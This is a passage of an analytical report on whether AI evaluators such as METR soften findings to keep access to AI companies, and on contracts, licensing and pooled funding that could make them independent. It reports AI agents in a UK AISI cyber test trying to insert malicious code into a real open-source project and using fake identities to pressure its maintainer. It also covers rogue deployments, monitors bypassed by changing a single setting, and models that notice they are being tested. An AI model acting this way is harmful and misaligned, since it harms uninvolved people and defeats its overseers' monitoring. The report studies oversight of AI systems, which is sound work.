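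A doctor who read every article would have thought 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, when about half had. Turner could discover this only because a regulator held all the results.

### Reputation as a counterforce

Reviewers also have a reason to be honest, because a report is worth little if nobody believes it. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, which compares issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings, sets out this argument for rating agencies. An agency's whole business depends on investors' trust, so no single fee should be large enough to make it risk a false rating. However, the paper also notes several studies that found that who pays affects the level of ratings.

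In the model, a reviewer that withholds a finding risks its reputation. Suppose the reviewer with one client would lose 150 units if the public discovered that it had withheld the finding. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, its expected loss from silence is 15 units. Its net loss from publishing in full is 10 units, so it prefers publishing to silence. If the chance of discovery is only 2 per cent, the expected loss from silence is 3 units and the reviewer keeps quiet. Reputation therefore protects readers least when outsiders are unlikely to discover what a reviewer left out.

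Moore and colleagues similarly object that, for auditors, losing a client is an immediate cost, while a scandal is distant and may never happen. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a famous name to protect and an internal group to uphold its standards, but senior managers overruled that group's advice about the energy company Enron. Andersen lost its reputation and collapsed in 2002, after the scandal became public, but the risk of that loss had not kept its audits honest.

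The big rating agencies also had a lot to lose. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over their inflated ratings of mortgage securities, which had contributed to the financial crisis. S&P agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's about $860 million in 2017. Both are still in business and still charge issuers for ratings.

Reputation can encourage leniency, depending on whom the reviewer needs to impress. Under Gujarat's old rules, an auditor known for generous readings could expect more work from factories. But Duflo and colleagues also found some signs that auditors in the same market who were known for accuracy could charge more.

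### How far the evidence applies to AI evaluators

METR takes no fee from AI companies, so the findings about who pays do not apply to it directly. They apply better to Apollo Research, which charges for its work. But the relationship in the model can be valuable for reasons other than money. An evaluator that loses access can no longer study the most capable AI models, and may lose staff who joined to study them.

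Motives also differ. A pollution auditor in Gujarat probably gained little from reporting an accurate reading, whereas many people work at METR or Apollo because they worry about AI and want to find its faults. That worry gives them more reason to publish an unwelcome finding, but also more reason to protect their access, because next year's model may be more dangerous. An evaluator could therefore soften a finding for public-spirited reasons, and might find that temptation harder to resist than a bribe.

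Gujarat's factories could replace a strict auditor, but they still had to have an audit. AI companies can usually do without an evaluator altogether, and state laws have only begun to change this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that the annual audits required in Illinois will not start until 2028, and that a California law passed in September 2026 lets evaluators seek official recognition but does not require developers to use them.

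There are too few leading AI companies for an evaluator to spread its risk across ten equal hosts. The companies also watch one another, and one might hesitate to admit an evaluator that had just embarrassed a competitor. The evaluator would then be closer to the case where the other nine clients react.

The small number of AI evaluators, by contrast, should make them less lenient. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel list competition among the conditions that make monitors more lenient, and respected AI evaluators have few competitors. Duflo and colleagues likewise expect reputation to do more to keep auditors honest in markets with few of them, though they think recent American history shows that reputation is not enough without a regulator. This advantage may shrink as new firms enter the field, and Accenture's work at Anthropic is an early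 example of such entry.

Outsiders can seldom recheck an AI evaluator's findings, and this difference from other fields is the hardest to overcome. In Gujarat, a technician could return to the same chimney within days and measure the same pollutant against a fixed legal limit. By the time a second team arrives at an AI company, the company may have changed its model or monitoring software, or withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can rerun some tests on a released model, but not on one that a company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues point out that people can rarely tell from public information whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding.

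Many of AI evaluators' most important findings are also matters of judgement. No legal limit defines how many missed alarms make a monitoring system inadequate, and honest experts could disagree. Unconscious bias can have the most influence in cases like this, where the evidence is ambiguous and a lenient reading is defensible. Evaluators are unlikely to invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, so the modest leniency in factory inspections is probably a better guide to how dependence affects their judgement. But no study has measured the size of the effect among AI evaluators.

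Drug trials may be the closest parallel to AI evaluations. A drug company can make its product look good, even when the researchers are competent, by choosing what they compare and which results are published. An AI company can similarly choose which systems evaluators examine, and may have a say in what they publish. The FDA has a record of drug trials, but nobody has a similar record of every evaluation that AI companies have commissioned, limited or refused.

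## Do AI evaluators censor themselves?

METR partly answered this question about itself in a footnote to its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, describing how its need for good relations with AI companies had influenced the work. No other AI evaluator appears to have published such a specific admission.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

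Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR listed the main terms:

- A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information.
- A company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself.
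- No company could veto the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after reading their comments.

Four companies finished the exercise. Because companies had the right to leave silently, readers would not know if a fifth had started it and dropped out, though nothing suggests that one did.

METR did not mark every redaction either. It mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note in the text. METR had been more forthcoming about its GPT-5 report in 2025, when a staff member, Lucas Sato, listed in an online comment what was missing without revealing its contents. The list included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of a checklist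 of assurances.

### What METR admitted

METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". This reliance had affected the design of the exercise, including the offer of a silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. For instance, METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes dropped claims that would have embarrassed a company, explaining that they were not "solidly defensible" and mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

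METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite all this. It called the exercise an excellent step towards outside assessment that others could repeat, and wanted clearer standards in future for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

In its summary, METR gave weak support and low relevance as its reasons for leaving out unflattering claims. But it did so in a paragraph about how relationships had affected its work, so it's understandable that one commenter thought METR had left the claims out to preserve those relationships.

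The table sorts METR's decisions using the distinction between self-censorship, ordinary caution and limits that an overseer has agreed to.

| What METR did | Best description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies leave silently | Negotiated limit | METR offered this before it had any findings |
| Let companies redact their own information | Negotiated limit | METR had no right to publish the information without approval |
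| Set a high bar for contesting redactions | Negotiated limit, with a motive close to self-censorship | METR could not publish the passages, but it could have argued for more of them |
| Left out some unflattering claims | Caution, if METR treated flattering claims the same way | METR considered the claims weak and marginal |
| Avoided comparing companies | Probably self-censorship | METR gave no scientific reason for it |
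| Sent a draft a week early | Caution | The companies could correct mistakes but not block publication |

METR set a high bar for contesting redactions, and so held back objections rather than findings. David Walker did much the same when he chose not to appeal in his case against Dick Cheney. No one can tell how much more the public would have learned if METR had objected more often, because the companies might have refused anyway.

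The omitted claims are harder to classify. Suppose one engineer guesses that a company's monitoring software misses a tenth of the misbehaviour it should catch. METR could reasonably omit one person's guess. But if it published another engineer's guess that the software missed almost nothing, it would be requiring stronger evidence for bad news than for good news. METR has not said how it treated favourable claims with equally weak support.

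METR does not object to comparisons in general. Its confidentiality policy lets staff say that one company's model did better than another's on tests of autonomy, if the information is public. But METR avoided comparisons in this report, and listed that choice alongside the effects of its relationships. It did not mention two reasons that could have justified the choice: each company may have supplied different information, so a ranking could have misled readers, and a company that expected to come last might have refused to join.

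The omission matters to readers outside the companies. A bank choosing between two AI products, or a legislator deciding where to send investigators, would want to know which company monitors its agents worst. A ranking would also give the lowest-ranked company a reason to improve.

METR's defence is compatible with its admissions, because a report can leave things out and still be right about everything it includes. The defence alone is weak evidence, since biased reviewers can sincerely believe they are objective. But METR volunteered that its relationships had influenced it, even though saying so did not help its reputation for independence.

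METR was less frank with its supporters. In a progress report for March to June 2026, it called the study the most rigorous independent assessment to date of catastrophic risks from AI development. It linked to the full text but did not mention the qualifications about silent exits and the effect of its relationships.

By its own account, METR held back, at least in how hard it contested redactions and how it presented the companies. It considered none of this important enough to change its conclusions.

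### A harsh review that Anthropic could have vetoed

METR published a much more critical document on 20 October 2026, under worse terms. Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines part of the August edition. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it.

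The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

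Anthropic made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording and improved part of their methodology after hearing from the company, but did not change any conclusions.

One of their findings is especially good evidence of candour. The internal version contained examples, which Anthropic had left out of the public one, that persuaded the reviewers that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could have omitted this finding to please Anthropic with almost no chance of anyone noticing, because only someone who had read the internal version could have known about it. In the model of the publishing decision, an omission that nobody can discover doesn't hurt a reviewer's reputation, so the reviewers probably published the finding because they thought readers should know.

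### The November reports on Anthropic's research

METR published two further documents about Anthropic on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review but, unlike in October, METR did not say that Anthropic could veto it.

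The second document was METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and conversations with researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

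Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to tasks with clear instructions and answers that people could grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. In its main calculation, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks were rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the increase, but called that estimate subjective.

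METR also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company's public report described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. It thought telling readers that the figure was about two would have been more informative than telling them it was below two.

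METR published the comparison, and Anthropic let it do so. An evaluator anxious to keep its access might have let Anthropic's wording stand, since the public statement was defensible, the difference was small, and few people could have spotted it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that the details could help other developers speed up their own research. METR recorded that reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redactions were negotiated, and METR told readers where they mattered.

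Anthropic may not have minded the headline finding much. Dario Amodei had already called the use of AI to build better AI his first concern in September. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR had confirmed something Anthropic's leaders were already saying in public, so publishing it took less courage than publishing the findings about Anthropic's monitoring.

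### The UK institute and Claude Mythos 5

A government evaluator published some of the most damaging findings about an individual model. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that models it was testing had taken unauthorised action on the real internet. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and had created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it.

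The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the institute's technical paper, which counted 19 cases of unauthorised action in 122 attempts at two challenges. The institute believed the agents' attempts had failed and knew of no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, as nine of 43 runs.

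The institute then replayed the scenario. In its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it found that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When the institute asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. These results suggest that the attacks were not simply due to a failure to understand the harm.

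Anthropic published its own assessment alongside the institute's and described the model's conduct as severely dishonest. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. The institute had found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. It published this even though the finding is awkward for a company that wants credit for its training.

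The institute also had unusual reasons to be open. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, and at least one person outside had received messages from the fake accounts. This would have been hard to keep secret, and a failed cover-up would have caused a scandal. Anthropic was also cooperating. The institute's candour in August and October is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with an embarrassing finding that nobody else knew about.

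### Why critical reports do not settle the question

Evaluators have published critical reports, so their dependence on AI companies does not silence them completely. It is harder to tell from these reports how much evaluators leave out.

Suppose two evaluators each find three severe faults and ten moderate ones. The first publishes all 13. The second publishes the three severe faults but only four of the moderate ones, to avoid annoying the company. Both evaluators look brave because both published severe faults, and nobody outside knows that the second left out six moderate ones.

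The public record of METR's work looks a little like the second case. METR published serious criticisms of Anthropic, and the unflattering claims it admitted leaving out were ones it considered marginal. The model of the publishing decision predicts this pattern for an evaluator with something to lose. But a careful evaluator with nothing to lose would also leave out marginal claims with weak support, because they don't belong in a report, so the pattern alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of evaluator.

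The record also comes mainly from companies that chose to be examined. On METR's *Updates* page, seven entries between October 2025 and November 2026 cover tests or reviews of Anthropic's models and practices, and three cover OpenAI's. None covers Google or Meta alone. A company that would punish criticism has good reason not to invite METR, so METR's frankness about Anthropic does not show how it would treat a company less tolerant of criticism.

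Anthropic may even benefit from a critical review. It has said that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, and a review with real criticism is better evidence of that than a friendly one. The findings still embarrass the company, but its willingness to publish them improves its reputation. Evaluators then risk less by being harsh, at least until they find something that would make the company cancel a product launch or face a lawsuit.

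Events in 2026 suggest that moderate criticism was safe. In March, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled some of the company's monitors with modest effort. METR published this, and in October it received broader access than before. On 22 October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring over three weeks. Less than a month later, OpenAI announced a further agreement with METR. An evaluator who saw this would have less reason to expect retaliation. METR may still have lost smaller privileges that nobody disclosed, such as quick answers to its questions.

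### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI punished some of its employees in a case that involved an evaluator. On 9 October 2026 it announced that it had "parted ways" with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers both sides.

OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not specify what they had done. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

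Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep the most advanced AI models open to monitoring. According to a letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

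Both accounts may be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information it needs, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more eagerly against people who have annoyed it. Outsiders cannot judge without knowing what Korbak told METR and what OpenAI had authorised him to tell it. There is no public sign that METR complained about his conduct.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had made people less willing to speak freely and disagree openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. Their fear could be justified even if OpenAI's account is correct, because if the company will not explain which conversations were unacceptable, cautious employees will avoid any that might be.

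### An honest evaluator with silent sources

METR can publish everything it knows and still mislead readers if the people who know about the worst problems never talk to it. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators by telling them what they are missing. An evaluator can request a monitoring system's records, but it may learn only from an employee that the system does not cover a certain group of agents.

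Fear among engineers could make an evaluator less likely to learn of a fault, even if the evaluator remained just as honest and its report looked just as thorough. Suppose five engineers know about a fault, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one will mention it is 83 per cent. If the dismissal of a colleague reduces each engineer's chance to 5 per cent, the evaluator's chance of hearing about the fault falls to 23 per cent.

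Interviews could even give false reassurance. An evaluator might truthfully report that none of the nine employees it interviewed had raised a serious concern. Readers would need to know whether those employees thought it was safe to raise one. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack found the OpenAI researchers it spoke to forthcoming, but those conversations took place before the dismissals.

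Federal law gives inspectors general some help with this problem. It forbids officials to retaliate against employees who give information to an inspector general, unless the employee knowingly lies, and it restricts when an inspector general may reveal an employee's identity. The protection is imperfect, since an angry manager can find other reasons to block a promotion, but it at least makes clear to employees that they may speak.

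Staff at AI companies have less protection when they talk to evaluators. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. It does not list private evaluators as recipients. An engineer who took the same information to METR would have to rely on the company's permission or another law.

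### Fear of losing access or facing legal action

Most of the published evidence on fear concerns researchers working without a company's invitation, who use a product as ordinary customers, look for faults and publish what they find. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, cited by Adan and colleagues, that researchers who probe AI models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

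Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen around the end of 2023 after he showed that the product could reproduce images very close to frames from well-known films. When he opened new accounts to continue, Midjourney banned those too. Companies have legitimate reasons to stop people from abusing their products, but it can be hard to tell a tester from an abuser because both try to make the product do things it shouldn't.

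Some of the most relevant survey evidence comes from research on social media. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed academics and civil society groups in September 2023, after X ended free access to much of its data and sued a group that reported on hate speech on the platform. Reuters reported that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X. Most respondents feared that X might sue them over their findings or their use of its data. A federal judge dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2024, concluding that the company wanted to punish the group for its speech.

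Computer security researchers have similar worries. In a 2016 survey for a US Commerce Department agency, 60 per cent said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw in its product. Both surveys asked about fears and plans, which may overstate what people would actually do. People who feel strongly about legal threats may also have been more likely to respond.

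Evaluators such as METR and Apollo have agreements that permit them to test the models, so they have less reason than outsiders to expect a lawsuit as long as they keep to the terms. But they have more access to lose than an ordinary customer, who can sometimes open another account. An evaluator who breaks an NDA would also face a stronger legal claim than an outsider who never signed one.

Money is probably not METR's main worry. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so no single company could easily cut off its funding. But it still needs the companies' unreleased models and free computing for much of its work. Anthropic has said that an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it examines, and METR meets the financial part of that standard more easily than the operational part.

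Nobody appears to have published a survey asking AI evaluators' staff whether they had softened a finding, or wanted to. Adan and colleagues rely on Meredith Whittaker's account of implicit pressure, which explains how self-censorship could happen but does not measure how often it does. There is also some evidence of boldness. For example, Alex Meinke publicly accused OpenAI of narrowing Apollo's assessment.

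### How to measure self-censorship

The most direct way to test for self-censorship would be to compare private reports with public ones. METR wrote four private reports before the public Frontier Risk Report. A researcher trusted by METR and the companies could read all five under an NDA and list every finding. For each finding missing from the public report, the researcher would record whether a company had redacted it or METR had chosen to leave it out.

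A test for self-censorship could compare the share of unfavourable findings that METR left out with the share of favourable ones. Suppose the private reports contained 40 unfavourable findings and companies redacted ten of them. If METR itself dropped nine of the other 30, it left out 30 per cent. If it dropped two of 20 favourable findings, it left out 10 per cent. The gap of 20 percentage points would be evidence of self-censorship, but only if the two groups of findings were equally important and equally well supported. Independent experts could rate the findings for importance and support without knowing which ones METR had published.

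This comparison would miss anything METR left out of the private reports. Those reports went to the companies, so a nervous evaluator might already have softened them. Early drafts and interview notes would be better evidence, though METR would have to keep them and agree to share them.

Evaluators can also publish successive versions of a report. In May, METR (2026) released both its original review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and an updated review that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on the differences between the two. Readers can see whether METR became gentler and whether Anthropic had done enough to justify that.

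Another approach is to compare an evaluator's work with and without a company's help. METR can test some publicly available models without special permission, so it could check whether its reports on those are harsher than its reports on models that a company gave it early. But access gives an evaluator more information as well as something to lose, and an evaluator with internal documents might reach a more favorable conclusion because the documents were reassuring. The research on credit ratings had the same problem.

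An experiment could test whether evaluators write milder reports because they want to be invited back or because they have better information. Researchers could give experienced evaluators the same invented file about an AI company, ask each to write a report, and tell a random half that the company would decide whether to invite them back. If that half wrote milder reports, better information could not explain the difference, because everyone had the same file. The experiment would be cheap and would reveal no secrets, but an invented company cannot reproduce months of friendly contact with real engineers.

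Former staff could explain how particular decisions came about. Their work no longer depends on the companies' cooperation, and they would remember arguments over drafts that don't show in the published text. But their NDAs may still bind them, and some will now work for AI companies or hope to. Others may have left after a quarrel and remember their old colleagues unkindly.

Anonymity is also difficult in such a small field, since METR lists only 27 technical staff apart from its leaders. Survey researchers sometimes protect respondents by having each toss a coin in private, then answer yes if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. A yes then incriminates nobody, and the researchers can still estimate the true rate from the total. With 30 respondents, however, the margin of error for a true rate of 20 per cent would be about 35 percentage points, too wide to be useful. With 300,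 it would fall to about 11 points. To find that many, researchers would probably have to combine current and former staff from private evaluators and government institutes in several countries.

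## Arrangements that could make AI evaluators more independent

AI companies decide who evaluates them, what the evaluators see and whether to invite them back. Researchers and legislators have proposed ways to limit each of these powers by contract or by law. Contracts are quicker to put in place because a company only has to sign one, but the company can refuse to sign another when it ends.

### Contract terms agreed in advance

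Charnock and colleagues want evaluators and companies to settle the main terms before an assessment starts. Evaluators would get the same access as company staff who do similar work. The company would grant requests for further access unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to give the evaluator.

METR's test of Anthropic's monitors in March 2026 is a good argument for giving evaluators broad access. Monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass it. METR thought some of the faults it found would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. If Anthropic had chosen which files to hand over, it might have left out the relevant one without realising it mattered.

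A company's right to redact is only as narrow as the grounds its contract allows. Dario Amodei has proposed four: security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and other parties' confidential information. Commercial sensitivity could cover most of what a company knows about training its models, so a contract would need to define it. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation were looser still, allowing it to redact anything non-public except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

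Some companies may refuse to take part unless they can stop publication. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings but still require disclosure of the review's purpose and dates, so readers would know that a review had taken place. If a company had used the silent exit that METR offered for its Frontier Risk Report, readers would not have known about the review at all.

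A contract can also specify who must be told about a serious problem. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal process for this. Anthropic fixed one monitoring gap less than 24 hours after METR found it, but METR had no agreed way to escalate the problem if the company had done nothing. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee responsible for responding, with the board or a similar body as the next step. Eventually they want the most serious cases to go to a government body, though they acknowledge that this could make companies less willing to take part voluntarily.

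These terms would protect evaluators during an assessment, but would not oblige a company to arrange another. They would also be hard to enforce, because courts usually award money for a broken contract, and an evaluator loses little money when it is refused a document. An evaluator that sued one company might not find another willing to host it. Written terms would probably be useful mainly because evaluators could tell readers when a company broke them. If most companies signed the same terms, readers would also notice when one left out a clause.

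### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's common baseline for credible independent evaluations, dates from December 2025. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally should be able to examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over their scope, methods and presentation of results.

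Kalkar and colleagues report that, under AEF-1, people should also not help evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. The forum has set further conditions for embedded assessments, including full editorial control and no significant commercial ties to the company. Accenture would have trouble meeting the condition on commercial ties because of its joint investment with Anthropic.

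A shared minimum makes it easier for an evaluator to turn down a rushed or restricted test, because it can point to a rule that its competitors also follow. But a newcomer could still accept worse terms to win the work. AEF-1 is also of little use to evaluators with no access because, as Adan and colleagues point out, it judges a particular evaluation and assumes the evaluator was able to carry it out.

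### Protection for uninvited researchers

Researchers working without a company's invitation need a different kind of protection. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour that would stop companies from suing these researchers and limit companies' power to close their accounts. For example, universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, or researchers could have a proper appeal.

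Computer security already has something similar. The US government's cybersecurity agency advises organisations to treat good-faith research under their published policies as authorised, and to promise not to sue over it. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges for good-faith security research.

AI researchers have had less success. In October 2024 American copyright officials refused them an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks, reasoning that the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change. Brundage and colleagues have since called for safe harbours that protect only auditors who follow established good practice. A draft federal bill released in June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would go further by giving licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits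 except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

A safe harbour can base protection on conduct rather than job titles, so that criminals can't qualify by posing as researchers. It would cover someone who reports a fault privately and leaves other customers' data alone, but not someone who sells the fault.

Tests that could harm third parties pose a harder problem. In the British institute's tests of July 2026, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. An AI company's promise not to sue its evaluators could not stop that project's maintainer from suing them. A law granting evaluators immunity could, but then the maintainer might have had to bear the loss if the attack had succeeded. Brundage and colleagues warn against leaving such a gap in liability.

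A safe harbour reduces the fear of lawsuits and bans. It does not give anyone access to unreleased models, so it helps outside researchers more than it helps METR or Apollo.

### Licensed auditors, and someone to check them

Other proposals would turn evaluation into a regulated profession. Brundage and colleagues suggest four assurance levels, which show how far an auditor relied on the company's word. The first is the best current practice. At the second, auditors get more access to non-public information and examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

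Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the accounting firms that audit publicly traded companies.

Kalkar and colleagues describe a possible system for what they call independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Before testing, the evaluator would record its question, its methods and the evidence it needed, and would have to justify any later change. If a company pressed an evaluator to narrow its work partway through, as Apollo's head of research accused OpenAI of doing, there would be a record of the change.

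An oversight body would then review some finished evaluations, including a random selection, high-stakes cases and those that had drawn credible complaints. If it found unsupported conclusions, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and it could lose its licence after repeated failures. Evaluators would have a stronger reason to be candid, because someone with access to the confidential evidence might discover that they had softened a finding.

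Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. The ban would not cover METR's help with companies' safety policies, because METR does not charge for it.

However, licensing cannot create experts. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff. They cite a Center for Democracy and Technology paper that describes "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and warns of a monoculture in how they think about risk. A licensing board drawn from the same circle might approve its members' friends and shut out newcomers who think differently.

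They propose licensing evaluators for particular kinds of work, so that a small group could qualify without being good at everything. They also suggest slipping test cases with known answers into evaluators' ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. These cases would show whether an evaluator had missed a planted fault, whatever the evaluator's opinions about AI. But the standards and institutions needed to certify AI evaluators do not yet exist.

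An oversight body can also lose its independence. The law that created the PCAOB let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dismiss the board's members only for good cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection, because the SEC's commissioners were also thought to be protected from dismissal by the President. A similar board for AI could face the same problem.

### Insufficient evidence as a finding

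Suppose an auditor asks for the records of 12 monitoring systems and the company supplies eight, all of which look sound. If the auditor can only give a pass or a fail, it will probably pass the company because it has no proof of a fault. The company may then have gained by withholding the records of the other four systems.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an evaluator should be able to report insufficient evidence as a valid result. The report would list what passed, what failed and what could not be assessed. A company could then no longer get a clean result by withholding the records most likely to reveal problems.

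Financial auditors have long been able to report that they lack enough evidence to give an opinion, which they call a disclaimer of opinion. GAO has issued one on the US government's consolidated accounts every year for more than 25 years, mainly because of poor records at the Defense Department, which has kept its budget. A disclaimer is more serious for a company with publicly traded shares, because the SEC generally won't accept annual accounts that carry one. Whether a finding of insufficient evidence changed an AI company's behaviour would depend on whether a regulator, insurer or large customer treated it as a problem.

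A timid evaluator might also use the finding to avoid criticising a company. To make this harder, Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record each request for further access, why they made it and how it affected the assessment. An evaluator that had received everything it asked for could not easily claim that evidence was missing.

They would also send access disputes to an arbitrator whose decision would bind both sides. The company could offer other evidence instead of the disputed access, and the arbitrator would decide whether it was good enough. The European Union's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who request data from large online platforms. Arbitration would remedy a broken access term better than a lawsuit, as long as the arbitrator could decide within days.

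### Pooled fees and assigned evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring AI companies to pay into a common fund and having an independent administrator choose and pay the evaluators. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators would receive their fees as they completed agreed stages, with no bonus for favourable results or for finding more faults.

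If the administrator assigned evaluators, a company could not choose a lenient one. If two of five qualified evaluators were lenient, a company that knew which ones could hire one of them every year. With random assignment, it would have a 40 per cent chance of getting a lenient evaluator in any year and a 16 per cent chance two years running. The experiment in Gujarat supports the idea, although it combined random assignment with central payment and surprise checks.

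Under the proposal, evaluators would submit their plans as bids instead of being chosen by lottery. A committee would compare costs only among the bids that met its technical and security standards. This should produce better matches than random choice, but it gives the committee a lot of power. Kalkar and colleagues suggest fixed terms, disclosure of conflicts and rotation where several evaluators qualify.

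A company might object to showing its secrets to evaluators it had not chosen. Under the proposal, it could challenge an evaluator that lacked the necessary skills or had a documented conflict of interest, but it could not pick evaluators for their leniency. The oversight body would vet evaluators' security, and those who mishandled secrets could lose their licences and face legal action.

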